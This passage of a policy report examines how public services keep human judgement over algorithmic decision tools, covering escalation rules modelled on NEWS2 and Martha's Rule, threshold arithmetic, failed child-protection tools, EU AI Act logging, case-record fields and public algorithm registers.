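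The caseworker also has less to check a recommendation against. A doctor who doubts a recommended antibiotic can look up a clinical guideline, but a caseworker rarely has anything comparable on whether a 46-year-old warehouse worker would gain from training. She can check the facts about Daniel, but she can't use her professional knowledge to judge whether the cut-off should be 60%, because that is a question of budget.

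Harm is also harder to notice. If software misses a drug allergy, the patient may react within hours and staff can report it. If Daniel gets too little support, he stays unemployed for a year, but so do some people with plenty of support, so nobody will report this as an incident. Medicine has slow harms too, such as a missed cancer, but a safety officer in a job centre would face them almost every day. If she waited for reports, her log would fill up with crashes and complaints but omit the most common mistake.

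Patients can usually refuse what a doctor recommends, but jobseekers who turn down a placement can lose benefits. Daniel therefore has less reason to be honest with his caseworker than a patient has with a doctor, and he may hide a health problem if he thinks the caseworker will judge him unavailable for work. Longer conversations and wider discretion help Daniel less if he can't safely tell the truth. One solution is to let someone else decide on sanctions, so that the caseworker can concentrate on helping him.

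A benefits office is more like a health insurer than a hospital, because it controls money that someone needs and can save money by refusing. That makes California's law the best guide to sanctions. But when an insurer refuses treatment, a doctor has usually requested it and can phone the person responsible to argue. Daniel often has nobody to argue for him, because his caseworker both advises him and controls his access to support. A service could let a GP, a support worker or a union representative make the request with him, and require the decision-maker to respond to their reasons.

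### When the rules would only add paperwork

Suppose Daniel's service adopts all of these rules but leaves the meetings at ten minutes. The screen shows the score and the gap in his history, the safety officer has a long hazard log, and the refusal letter gives the caseworker's name and telephone number. But the caseworker's manager questions anyone who departs from the tool more than five times a month. The caseworker has more information than before but no more freedom to act on it, so critics would be right to say that the rules add paperwork without giving her authority.

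The health rules do not fully protect professional judgement, even in health care. NHS England credits its standards with helping organisations identify and reduce risks, but does not compare those organisations with others without them. A licence doesn't guarantee careful review either, since a registered doctor with thirty seconds for each case may do worse than an unlicensed caseworker with half an hour.

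That last comparison also supports copying the rules, because many of their protections work without a licence. A warning about missing data is useful to anyone who has time to act on it, and an official can hear why someone missed an appointment without having medical training. Child protection also has the advantage that its social workers already have a regulator. It makes sense for a job centre to adopt each duty together with the power needed to carry it out. For example, a caseworker who has to explain a refusal needs the power to grant the request, and a safety officer who approves an update needs the power to reject it.

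A service that can make only one change should probably keep paying people until an official has heard them, because this protects claimants even if the official is busy. The cost may be modest. Suppose a decision takes an extra week and 1,000 people a month each keep £100 for that week, a total of £100,000. If officials then reject 27% of the reported failures, as Services Australia did in the Penalty Zone, £27,000 of that will have gone to people who should have received it anyway. The service could try to recover the other £73,000 where the law allows, or accept the loss.

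## How should a service decide which cases must go to someone more senior?

A rule that only a senior official may cancel a benefit is easy to follow, because staff know when they are about to cancel one. Cases like Daniel's are harder, because nothing about his placement looked unusual and his caseworker had no reason to show it to anyone. If the service only tells staff to escalate "complex" cases, each caseworker has to guess what that means, and her guess may depend on how busy the senior caseworker looks.

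A useful escalation rule specifies conditions that staff can recognise and who must respond when they occur. Services can choose from at least six triggers for escalation.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A score above a set line | Risk spread over many entries that nobody would add up by hand | Anything outside the data, and people just below the line |
| Missing or conflicting data | Scores that depend on a bad record | Errors that look plausible |
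| A severe or irreversible consequence | Cancelled benefits and dismissed child protection reports, even when everyone agrees | Small decisions that add up |
| Disagreement between practitioner and tool | Cases where the practitioner or the data may lack something important | Cases where both are wrong |
| A client's objection | Facts that only the client knows | People who don't know they can object, or are afraid to |
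| A disclosure of harm | Immediate danger | Hints that nobody recognises |

Most of these triggers would have missed Daniel. His score was below the threshold, he disclosed no harm, and he could not object to an omission he knew nothing about. A missing-data trigger would have worked, but only because the clerk left two years blank. If the clerk had entered them as unemployment, the file would have looked complete. A blank need not go straight to someone senior, since the caseworker can quickly ask Daniel about it. The caseworker should escalate if his answer conflicts with the record and she can't tell which is right.

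Rules that send a case to someone senior when the consequences are severe tend to apply too late, as Australia's demerits showed. A service can also have a senior staff member review the step that moves someone into a harsher stage, in addition to the final cancellation.

Cases where staff disagree with the tool need the most care. Sending every override to a senior colleague would discourage staff from disagreeing, and such a rule can easily end up protecting a budget, as Sweden's approval committee shows. A second opinion makes most sense when an override would leave someone with less help or protection than the tool recommended, as with Poland's profile III.

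### NEWS2 as a model

British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), to detect when an adult patient is getting worse. Staff take six routine measurements, such as pulse and temperature, and give each one points for how far it is from normal. They then add up the points, including extra points if the patient needs oxygen.

The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body that developed the score, set a response for each level. The table combines the College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) with the time limits in its *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020). These time limits apply when a score of 5 or more is new for the patient.

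| Score | Who responds | How fast | How often staff measure again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody new | | At least every 12 hours |
| 1–4 | A registered nurse, who decides whether to escalate | No fixed limit | At least every 4–6 hours |
| 3 points on one measurement | The patient's medical team | Urgently | At least hourly |
| 5–6 | A clinician competent to assess acutely ill patients | Within 60 minutes | Hourly at first |
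| 7 or more | A team with critical care skills | Within 30 minutes, then a senior clinician within 60 minutes if there is no improvement | Every 30 minutes at first |

The row for a single measurement exists because the total can be low even when one reading is extreme. A patient with a dangerously slow pulse and five normal readings would score only 3. According to the Royal College of Physicians (2017), the developers expected this to be very unusual but did not want staff to ignore it. They also wanted the score to be sensitive enough to trigger calls to the response teams when needed, without overwhelming them.

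The guidance treats missing information as a possible warning. If a ward lacks the equipment for one measurement, staff add up the rest, mark the score as incomplete and may call for help at a lower total. If they have the equipment but can't get a reading, they should call for help immediately, since the patient may be too ill for the equipment to work. If nobody knows whether a patient's confusion is new, staff assume that it is. An employment service could similarly give a person more support until someone has explained why information is missing.

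Staff should also ask for an urgent review whenever a patient's condition worries them, whatever the score. A competent clinician may set a different threshold for a patient whose readings are always abnormal, but must record it. Judgement can therefore lead to more or fewer urgent reviews than the standard thresholds alone would.

The College also recommends that hospitals have an escalation process "to ensure that a response always occurs", day and night, but each hospital has to write its own. Before 2012 many hospitals had a warning score but no reliable response to it, especially outside office hours. This made the scores hard to evaluate, as with the Swiss tool that caseworkers ignored, because nobody could easily tell whether a score had failed or the doctor had come too late.

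A job centre can't simply reuse the numbers in the table. Before launch, researchers compared the original score with 33 others on almost 200,000 sets of observations, and few social services have comparable evidence. Even in medicine, the score is not meant for children under 16 or for pregnancy, and the 2020 guidance sets no action thresholds for patients outside hospital. The table's columns are more useful to other services than its rows, because each column specifies something that an instruction such as "escalate complex cases" leaves out.

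### When the patient raises the alarm

Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital. Her family had raised concerns, but staff did not respond. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, which England's hospitals began to introduce in 2024, patients, families and staff can ask a different team for a rapid review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.

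People made 19,177 Martha’s Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a monthly record of 1,678 in July 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026). The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026) gives the outcomes for the same period. Of those calls, 5,660 concerned acute deterioration. Staff moved the patient to more intensive or specialist care after 749 calls and changed the treatment in another way after 2,683, so about 18% of all calls led to one of these changes.

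NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives more detailed figures, up to March 2026. It shows that 60% of staff calls, 29% of family calls and 20% of patient calls concerned acute deterioration. Families called far more often than staff, however, so they raised 2,814 of the deterioration cases while staff raised 1,153. A trigger with a low hit rate can therefore still find most of the serious cases, which a manager might overlook if they used the rates alone to restrict the line to staff.

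The calls also show some of what scores miss. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded an early warning score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls. In 81% of these, the score would not have triggered escalation, yet 69% of that group went on to have a transfer or a change in treatment. A patient with a high score should already be getting a review, so relatives have less reason to phone, and the 81% therefore can't be read as the share of deteriorating patients that scores miss. Some patients would also have had the new treatment without a call, and there is no comparison group to show how many. NHS England advises caution with these figures and says that a fuller national evaluation will follow (NHS England, 2026).

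An open line has brought few calls so far, with 1,180 in March 2026 against roughly 1.5 million hospital admissions a month, although managers may worry about a flood of complaints. The mix of calls may be changing. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse reports more calls about complaints and waiting times, after years in which a similar local service received five to ten calls a month, mostly about patients who seemed to be getting worse. She suggests giving people somewhere else to take other concerns. A job centre would need to do the same, because jobseekers who dislike their adviser may ring the same number as those about to lose their rent money.

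Hospitals recorded 323 deterioration calls about patients aged 18 or under, and none came from the patients. Even when the patient was aged 16 to 18, families made 42 calls and staff made 10. Maya may have no parent she can ask to phone for her. A youth service therefore can't rely on a helpline, and its staff need to ask young people directly.

Hospitals also do this under Martha's Rule, which requires staff to ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse. Of the deterioration calls prompted by their answers, 80% led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

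### Thresholds written in words

English children's services mostly define their thresholds in words. The 2023 edition of the statutory guidance *Working Together to Safeguard Children* requires the council, police and health service in each area to publish a threshold document explaining when a family should get early help and when a case should go to the council's social workers. Local partners write their own document, so the threshold for early help can differ between neighbouring areas.

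The upper levels follow the Children Act 1989. A child is "in need" if, for example, she is unlikely to reach a reasonable standard of health or development without help from the council. If the council has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm, it must make enquiries.

This approach is much better than NEWS2 at covering situations that nobody has measured. Maya's message about her stepfather has no score, but any trained reader would recognise reasonable cause to suspect harm. However, two social workers can read the same neglect case and disagree about whether the harm is "significant", whereas two nurses can easily agree on whether a NEWS2 score is above a set threshold. Examples help, as long as staff don't treat them as a checklist and turn away a child whose situation isn't listed.

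The national guidance also gives a social worker one working day to decide what response a referral needs. If another professional disagrees with the decision, there is usually a local procedure for taking the dispute up through managers. Teachers can use this procedure, though Maya probably doesn't know it exists.

### Working out where to draw the line

Suppose a service receives 10,000 referrals a year, and 200 of them will lead to serious harm if nobody intervenes. The service scores every referral and sends the highest-scoring ones to senior staff.

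| Cases sent to seniors | Heading for serious harm | False alarms | Serious cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 500 | 80 | 420 | 120 |
| Highest 300 | 60 | 240 | 140 |
| 300 at random | 6 | 294 | 194 |

With 500 flags, fewer than one in six is correct and the service still misses 60% of the serious cases. These results don't necessarily mean the tool is bad. It does far better than choosing at random, and even a good tool will raise many false alarms when serious harm is rare. These errors may not be apparent from a supplier's accuracy figure. With 500 flags, the tool classifies 94.6% of referrals correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would get 98%.

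To decide whether to send one more case to a senior, compare what the review costs with what it is likely to achieve. Let p be the chance that the case is heading for serious harm. Let B be the benefit of a review if it is, and c the cost of the review, including the burden on the client. The service pays c every time but gains B only in the cases that need it, so the expected benefit is p × B. A review is worthwhile if

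pB > c, which means p > c/B

Suppose a review costs £100. The service values avoiding the harm at £10,000, and a senior's review prevents it in one in five cases where it would otherwise happen, so B is £2,000. The line is then 100/2,000, or 5%. If better training let seniors prevent the harm twice as often, the line would fall to 2.5% and more cases would qualify for review.

But the service may not have enough senior staff to review every case above the 5% line. In the table, 20 of the 200 cases between the 300th and the 500th are heading for serious harm, an average chance of 10%. Reviewing those 200 cases would cost £20,000 and bring an expected benefit of £40,000. If senior staff can review only 300 cases, the line has to rise to the probability of the 300th case, which might be 14%.

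Managers should write down both thresholds because they mean different things. Below 5%, a review does more harm than good on these assumptions. Between 5% and 14%, a case needs senior review, but the service has no one senior available to do it. If staff see only the 14% threshold, they may start to think that a case at 12% is safe.

A service that stops at 14% has put a price on serious harm, though some people will understandably object to doing so. Turning down a £100 review that has a 14% chance of being needed makes sense only if reaching a case that needs review is worth no more than about £714. Managers who find that figure shocking have a good argument for hiring another senior.

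The rule also means a service shouldn't rank cases by probability alone. Suppose one client has a 20% chance of missing a course, and a review would be worth £500 if she would otherwise miss it. Another has a 3% chance of losing his home after a benefit decision, and a review would be worth £20,000 if he would otherwise lose it. The expected benefits of review are £100 and £600, so his case should go first. The same reasoning supports the low legal threshold for child protection enquiries, where "reasonable cause to suspect" can be met well before harm is more likely than not.

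### False alarms in Los Angeles and Illinois

Los Angeles County and the software firm SAS tested a child protection tool called Project AURA in a pilot that ended in October 2014. The tool identified 171 cases at the highest risk and produced 3,829 false positives. These figures come from *The Number That Knocks* (2026), published by the newsletter Project Milk Carton, which relays a 2017 county report.

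About 4.3% of the 4,000 alerts were correct, or one for every 22 false alarms. Whether that is enough to justify reviewing them depends on c/B. With the 5% line from the example, the average alert would narrowly fail to justify a review. If reviews took less staff time, or the harm they might prevent was a child's death, the line could easily be 1%, and the average alert would justify a review. Capacity was the more obvious problem, because at two hours each, 4,000 reviews would take 8,000 hours, or a year's work for five full-time staff. The county reported that the false positives threatened to overwhelm a system that could not respond to so many alerts, and it dropped the project.

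A higher cut-off might have made the workload manageable, but the two totals don't show how many of the 171 cases would have stayed above it, or how many serious cases AURA missed. The county later piloted a separate model in three offices, reported improvements in child safety and decided in late 2024 to adopt it permanently, so AURA's failure doesn't prove that such tools can't work there.

The Illinois tool's more serious fault was that it gave thousands of children very high risk scores. In 2016 the state's child welfare department signed a $366,000 contract for Rapid Safety Feedback, which scored children from 1 to 100 on their probability of death or serious injury. Project Milk Carton, drawing on the Chicago Tribune and trade press, reports that more than 4,100 children scored 90% or higher. The tool gave 369 children under nine a score of 100%.

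If those scores had been real probabilities, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury. That figure is not credible, and the rule p > c/B fails with such scores because they put every one of these children above any sensible threshold. The tool had also failed to flag as high risk some children whose deaths made the news. The department's director ended the programme in December 2017.

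A service should therefore check whether its scores are calibrated before it uses them in the formula. If they are, about 20 in 100 cases with a score of 20% will turn out badly. If a tool ranks cases reliably but its scores aren't calibrated, the service can still use it to fill the 300 places, but not to work out how many places it needs.

### A better score or more staff?

A service could spend spare money on better data for the tool or on more people to act on its results. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues studied that choice in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), using a hypothetical profiling system for German employment offices. The system would pick out jobseekers at risk of being out of work for a year or more, and caseworkers would give them extra attention. The study used a 2% sample of Germany's administrative labour market records, with more than 60 million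 entries from 1970 to 2021.

The researchers sorted the data into five groups, ranging from basic personal details to long employment histories, and added them one at a time. Most of the gain came from one group, the person's past dealings with the employment agency, so a simple rule based only on those dealings might do nearly as well as a complicated model.

They then assumed, for illustration, that adding each group of data cost as much as helping another 5% of jobseekers. On that assumption, an agency should first buy the most informative data, because without it the agency would be choosing people almost at random, and then spend on helping more jobseekers. The real costs could change this order.

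Changing the aim could also change the advice. The German case counts how many people at risk the agency reaches, and does not measure how much the attention helps them. In a companion case on cash payments in Ethiopia, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that expanding data collection and payments together was best when success meant the number of poor households reached, but that spending much of the initial budget on data was better when they gave more weight to the very poorest.

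The study examines caseworkers' attention, not review by senior staff, but a service can use the same reasoning. If its tool already uses a client's history, the service may find more serious cases by adding another experienced staff member than by spending another year on data work. Interviews might add information missing from the records, but the study could not test this with its German data.

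### A one-page rule for a youth employment service

This example is for a service that supports people aged 16 to 24 and uses a tool to recommend a level of support. "Senior" means a named adviser with the skills for that kind of case, because a manager who has never handled a disclosure may not know how to help a young person who makes one.

| When this happens | Who takes the case | By when | If nobody responds |
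|---|---|---|---|
| A young person discloses harm or suicidal thoughts, or an adviser suspects danger | The duty safeguarding lead | At once, while the adviser stays with the young person | After 10 minutes the adviser calls the council's emergency social workers, or 999 if the danger is immediate |
| An adviser plans to end support, or to send a report that could cost someone benefits | A senior who has not worked on the case | Before anything takes effect | Support continues and the report waits |
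| A young person objects, or someone they trust objects for them | A senior from another team | Two working days | The service manager decides the next day, and the disputed decision waits |
| An adviser wants to give less support than the tool recommends | A senior adviser | Two working days | The young person gets the higher level |
| Important information is still missing or contradictory after the adviser has asked about it | A senior who can open the original records | Five working days | The young person gets the higher level |
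| The score is above this month's line | A senior adviser | Five working days | The manager sees a list of the waiting cases every Friday |

The page would also need a few standing rules:

- An adviser can escalate any case that worries her, whatever the score, and managers don't count this against her.
- She can give more support than the tool recommends without asking anyone.
- At every meeting she asks whether anything has got worse, and explains how to object.
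- Only the last line of the table may move when seniors are short of time.
- The senior tells the young person what she decided and why.

For disclosures made through a chat assistant, the same boundary applies, with the software's alert going straight to the duty worker.

The service should estimate the workload before it promises these times. Suppose it sees 300 young people a month and expects 4 disclosures, 15 plans to end support or report someone, 6 objections, 10 overrides towards less support and 15 unresolved records. At an average of 45 minutes each, these 50 cases take 37.5 hours. If seniors have 60 hours a month, the remaining 22.5 hours are enough for 30 cases chosen by score. The time left therefore determines the score threshold, which falls at the 30th-highest case.

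If disclosures and objections double the following month, there will be time for only 20 other reviews, so the threshold for review rises. The manager's Friday list then shows ten young people who would have had a review in a quieter month.

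## What should the record of a decision contain?

A service needs three documents because one can't serve all of its readers. A senior adviser who takes over a case needs to know what the first adviser saw on the screen, what the young person said, and why the two didn't match. An analyst who suspects that the tool misjudges carers needs less detail about many more cases. A member of the public may only want to know whether her job centre uses such a tool.

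| Record | Who reads it | What they use it for | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case entry | The client, the next practitioner, a reviewer or a court | To understand, correct or challenge one decision | As long as the decision affects the client or she can challenge it |
| System log | Analysts, the supplier, auditors and regulators | To find faults across many cases and check case entries | Long enough to compare predictions with outcomes |
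| Public register | Anyone | To learn which tools a service uses, for which decisions, and who decides | While the tool is in use, with old versions archived |

The last column gives recommendations, because legal limits vary. Data protection law prohibits a service from keeping personal data longer than it needs to, so managers should set each retention period in advance and record why they chose it.

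### What the AI Act requires in a log

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the article also lists the minimum a log must contain, including the identity of the people who verified each result. It has no such list for employment tools, so a log for Daniel's tool might comply without naming his caseworker.

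*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from confusion over who had which role. It proposes that logs also record when authority passes from one party to another, when someone checks the system, and who is responsible for the final decision. A supplier could reply that the article requires names only for biometric systems, so the legal argument is unsettled. The practical argument is stronger, because a log of Australia's unlawful cancellations could have shown the software working as designed without showing that no official had considered whether to cancel.

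The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a service to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, sets the same minimum for providers. If the supplier hosts the tool, the service may have no control over the logs, so its contract should entitle it to a copy.

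Six months is too short a time to keep the logs of most profiling tools. The tool used in Daniel's case predicts whether he will still be out of work in a year, so nobody can check the prediction if the service deletes the log after six months. The service could keep the log for longer, or copy the tool's version, inputs and output into the case entry before deleting it. Copying these details protects Daniel if he complains late, but analysts would still need a dataset, preferably without names, to test the model.

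The logging duties also apply later to tools already in use. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a tool in service before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 is covered only if its design changes significantly. The exception is tools intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A job centre that starts a three-year contract now could therefore finish it before the Act requires any logs.

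### Ten fields for a case entry

| Field | Who fills it in | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Software | Whether a fault found later affected this client |
| Inputs shown to the practitioner | Software | Whether she could have noticed an error or gap |
| Output, with any score and cut-off | Software | Whether the case was borderline |
| What she learned elsewhere | Practitioner | Whether she knew something the tool lacked |
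| Decision | Practitioner | Whether it differs from the output |
| Reason for following or departing from the tool | Practitioner | Whether she weighed the recommendation |
| Her name and her power to decide | Software | Who answers for the decision, and what else she could have chosen |
| Any escalation and the answer | Both people involved | Whether anyone responded |
| What she told the client | Practitioner | Whether the client had a chance to spot a mistake |
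| How to contest the decision | Software | Where the client can go, and by when |

The second field should contain only what appeared on the practitioner's screen, and the log should contain the model's full inputs. If the field listed everything the model used, Daniel's caseworker would seem to have ignored a work history that she never saw.

The record should also state what the caseworker had the power to decide, so that a reviewer does not blame her for failing to offer help that she could not give. A Swedish caseworker's entry in 2022 might have read "may choose intensive support; needs the committee for job search assistance".

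Software can fill in half the fields, which leaves the practitioner a few sentences to write. She should write what she learned and the reason for her decision herself, because drafting tools can invent or omit these details.

### Why agreement needs a reason too

Many services ask staff for a reason only when they disagree with the tool. Writing that reason might take three minutes of a ten-minute meeting, while agreeing takes one click. It also leaves a signed opinion in the file that a manager can quote if things go wrong, whereas a caseworker who wrongly agrees can say they followed the tool.

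Poland's profiling system worked this way. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, describes an expert workshop where participants discussed the system's recording of overrides as a way to monitor counsellors. *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services*, by Scott, Wang and colleagues, adds that some counsellors feared this monitoring. It also cites early official statistics in which staff accepted 99.4% of profiles. According to Delobelle and colleagues, counsellors accepted even profiles they knew were wrong. As the comparison with Sweden suggested, though, the recording rule probably doesn't explain all of this agreement.

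The rule also means that a reviewer can read in the file why staff disagreed, but in every other case cannot tell whether they checked carefully or just clicked through.

Requiring staff to give reasons both when they override the tool and when they follow it takes time. Suppose a service makes 10,000 decisions a year and staff follow the tool in 9,000 of them. At three minutes each, reasons for the overrides alone take 50 hours, and reasons for every decision take 500, or about a third of a full-time job. A quicker version would take 250 hours. Staff would record one fact in every case, at a minute each, and add a full reason for the overrides and 1,500 of the agreements, at two more minutes each. The 1,500 should include cases near the cut-off, cases with missing data, and cases where a mistake would do serious harm. Software could pick the rest at random after the adviser has saved her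 decision, so that she can't prepare only for the cases someone will read.

A serious objection to requiring written reasons is that staff will paste "agree with recommendation" into every record. Asking a specific question, such as "What did you learn that was not on the screen?", makes this less likely. "Nothing" has to be an acceptable answer, or advisers will make something up. If an adviser answers "nothing" 60 times in a row, her manager should first check whether her meetings are too short.

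### A 17-year-old with nowhere to sleep

Nadia, an invented 17-year-old, has left school and comes to a youth employment service. The tool recommends that she search for work alone. During the meeting she tells her adviser, Priya, that she has nowhere to sleep that night. A hurried adviser might write:

"Profile: search alone. Housing issues discussed and signposted. Client happy with plan. Review in 12 weeks."

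Every statement in that entry might be defensible, but "housing issues" could mean a noisy neighbour or a night on the street. Priya's entry uses the ten fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Support-level tool, version 4.2 |
| Inputs shown | Age 17; five GCSE passes; 91% attendance; lives with mother (school record from March) |
| Output | Search alone: 22% risk of being out of work and education in six months; more support starts at 40% |
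| Learned elsewhere | Nadia says her mother's partner told her to leave nine days ago. She has stayed with friends but has nowhere to sleep tonight. |
| Decision | Intensive support, with no job-search tasks until she has somewhere safe to live |
| Reason for departing | The tool relied on an old address. She needs a safe place to stay before she can look for work. |
| Decider and power | Priya Shah, adviser; may give more support without approval |
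| Escalation and answer | Rang the duty safeguarding lead at 2.20 pm. He joined us at 2.26 and rang children's services at 2.40. A social worker met Nadia at 4.15 and found her a room for tonight. |
| What I told Nadia | The recommendation, my decision, and who would receive her information. She read this entry and changed "left home" to "told to leave". |
| How to contest | A senior from another team will review it if she asks. I gave her the number and said that someone she trusts can call for her. |

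Suppose Nadia misses an appointment two months later and another adviser proposes ending her support. A reviewer with only the weak entry would see a client who was happy with her plan and then stopped coming. To learn more, the reviewer would have to ask the first adviser, who has met a couple of hundred people since. Priya's entry shows that Nadia had no job-search tasks and that the service should first find out where she is living.

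The reviewer can also check the service's own conduct. The safeguarding lead responded in six minutes, within the ten that the service's escalation rule allows. If he had not come, the entry would show whether Priya had rung the emergency social workers instead.

Priya's reason also points to a fault that may affect other people. The reviewer can report it to whoever is responsible for the model, and an analyst can search the log for everyone whose address was more than six months old. The weak entry would have counted as agreement with the tool, so nobody would have looked for the fault.

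An adviser may write a good entry after making a poor decision, or do excellent work and forget to record it. The log provides a partial check. If it shows that the recommendation appeared at 2.02 pm and Priya saved her decision at 2.18, she had time for a real conversation, but a gap of forty seconds would be hard to explain.

A more detailed record also lets more people read about a very difficult week in Nadia's life. The safeguarding lead could move the sentence about her mother's partner to a restricted file and leave "no safe place to stay" in the employment record, since a colleague who arranges job interviews needs to know only that.

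### What jobseekers want to see and correct

In October 2021, Scott and colleagues held a workshop in Berlin with 13 unemployed migrants, most of them refugees. The participants discussed their experience of the German employment service, drew changes onto poster-sized screenshots of its website, and reviewed a translated version of the questionnaire behind a Dutch profiling tool.

Most did not object to profiling if it helped them find direction, but did not want it used to deny them support. They expected something like the skills assessments they had taken before. One thought a low score would make them give up, while another expected to learn from it. A third warned that there was "enough pressure" already. Several wanted simpler language, and one woman complained that the service had offered her supermarket jobs although she had a degree. They also wanted counsellors to treat them with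 respect and see them as whole people.

The participants talked much more about how counsellors treated them than about correcting data. However, the group was small and fairly fluent in German, and its members were on a training course that the employment service paid for. People the service had turned away might have said more about mistakes. The case for contesting results comes mainly from Scott and colleagues, who recommend that services train counsellors to treat outputs as open to challenge and give jobseekers a way to challenge them. They note that jobseekers in Poland and Austria had no right to question or appeal their profiles.

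The case of the woman with the degree shows why correction still matters. If her file omitted the degree, she could quickly fix that once someone showed her the screen. If the counsellor ignored a degree that was in the file, she would need to challenge the decision, because correcting the data wouldn't help.

The Dutch tool gives counsellors a score for each risk factor, and Scott and colleagues want jobseekers to receive such information too. A service could end each meeting by showing the client the case entry in plain language, with an interpreter if necessary, and asking what is wrong or missing.

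How a service should correct a record depends on whether the person disputes a fact or an opinion. When Daniel points out his two years as a carer, the service should add them, run the tool again and reconsider his placement. It should also keep the old entry with the date of the change, or a reviewer might think that his caseworker had known about the caring all along. If he disputes her opinion that he lacks confidence, there may be no fact to replace, but the service can put his disagreement next to her opinion so that the next adviser reads both.

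### What public registers leave out

Australian federal agencies must publish the rules and practices they use to make decisions about the public. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked how well 23 agencies, all with legal authority to use software for such decisions, did this for automated decisions. Its staff searched the agencies' websites much as a member of the public would, and did not ask the agencies.

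OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies (17%) disclosed that they automated decisions. Nine others mentioned the subject without confirming any use, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automated decisions, and the four that disclosed automation did not clearly explain how it worked.

The 17% is the share of agencies with the power to automate that disclosed using it. Some of the others may never have used it, so the figure is not the disclosure rate among users. Outside sources pointed to use by two more agencies according to the report's text, or three according to its results table, which means that four of the six or seven known users disclosed it. This count would miss any agency that automates without disclosing it or attracting outside attention.

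Services Australia, whose software unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments, was one of the four. Its web page about automation describes three broad types, which would not help anyone find a decision where the law requires discretion but the software exercises none. OAIC recommends that agencies list the decisions they automate and name the statute that lets them do so. If such a list had also quoted the legal power behind each decision, a welfare lawyer could have seen "may cancel" beside an automatic cancellation and asked who was deciding whether to cancel.

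The recommendations cover simple calculators as well as AI. This matters because many consequential tools are old and simple. A register limited to AI could leave out Poland's points formula. One Australian agency said it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically.

Under Australia's freedom of information law, an unpublished rule must not disadvantage someone who could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had they known the rule. A jobseeker penalised for ringing at 9.15, when an unpublished rule required a call by 9.00, could argue that the penalty was unlawful on this ground.

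The Law Council of Australia's *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines* notes that the draft guidelines now refer to the report's recommendations. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, from 10 December 2026 agencies must disclose in their privacy policies when software makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people.

Canada has gone further by publishing a single federal register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register's November 2025 first edition. Each entry has fields for the tool's purpose, users, developer, data sources and expected results. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, and 24% of entries did not specify their data.

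The entries rarely explained how staff learn to use a tool, and many did not mention that the tool could be wrong. A border agency tool that ranks and flags possible matches draws on 28 banks of personal data, but its entry included almost nothing about how officers review the flags. Another model identifies Employment Insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. A claimant would want to know whether anyone checks the model's result before the department leaves her payment unchanged.

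Das and colleagues studied only the register, so an omission from it doesn't prove that staff lack training or discretion. A field about discretion would add a lot for tools that flag people, but little for the many systems among the 409 that search documents or translate text.

Canadian departments must also publish the impact assessments that determine how much human involvement a system needs. Das and colleagues cite a count of 303 automated tools, of which only 4% had a publicly available government assessment. Some of the others may not have needed one, since the directive covers only software that makes or supports administrative decisions. UK public bodies describe their tools using a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

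The EU's rule has a stronger sanction. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, once the high-risk duties apply, a public authority must not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU database. Providers that claim an exemption for a listed system must still register it and document why the exemption applies. The EU cut two items from the registration entry for these systems in 2026. National authorities can ask to see the provider's assessment of why the exemption applies.

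A register entry for Daniel's tool could fill most of the gaps by adding four items: the decision the tool informs and the legal power to make it, who decides and what they can change, how often staff depart from the recommendation, and how to ask for a review. None of these would reveal the selection criteria that DWP has argued it must keep secret to prevent fraud.

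## How can a service test whether its staff still decide?

Priya's entry shows that she overrode the tool for a good reason, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake that Nadia never mentioned. A service that says its staff decide is claiming that they would usually notice such mistakes, and it can test that claim.

Few rules require a service to test whether its staff still decide. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers about American risk tools, all of which discussed how people should use or oversee government software. He found no policy that required agencies to test, before launch, how well people and the software worked together.

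### Green's case against relying on oversight

Twenty of the 41 documents restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that staff had discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably prevents harm. An agency can avoid the first restriction by having someone click to approve each decision. Discretion does not help if people use it badly, and judges in several American courts often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, so showing Daniel's caseworker the reasons for his score may not be enough to solve his problem.

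An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than its staff, so asking those staff to spot the tool's bad predictions may be unreasonable. Green considers spotting them harder than making a prediction from scratch.

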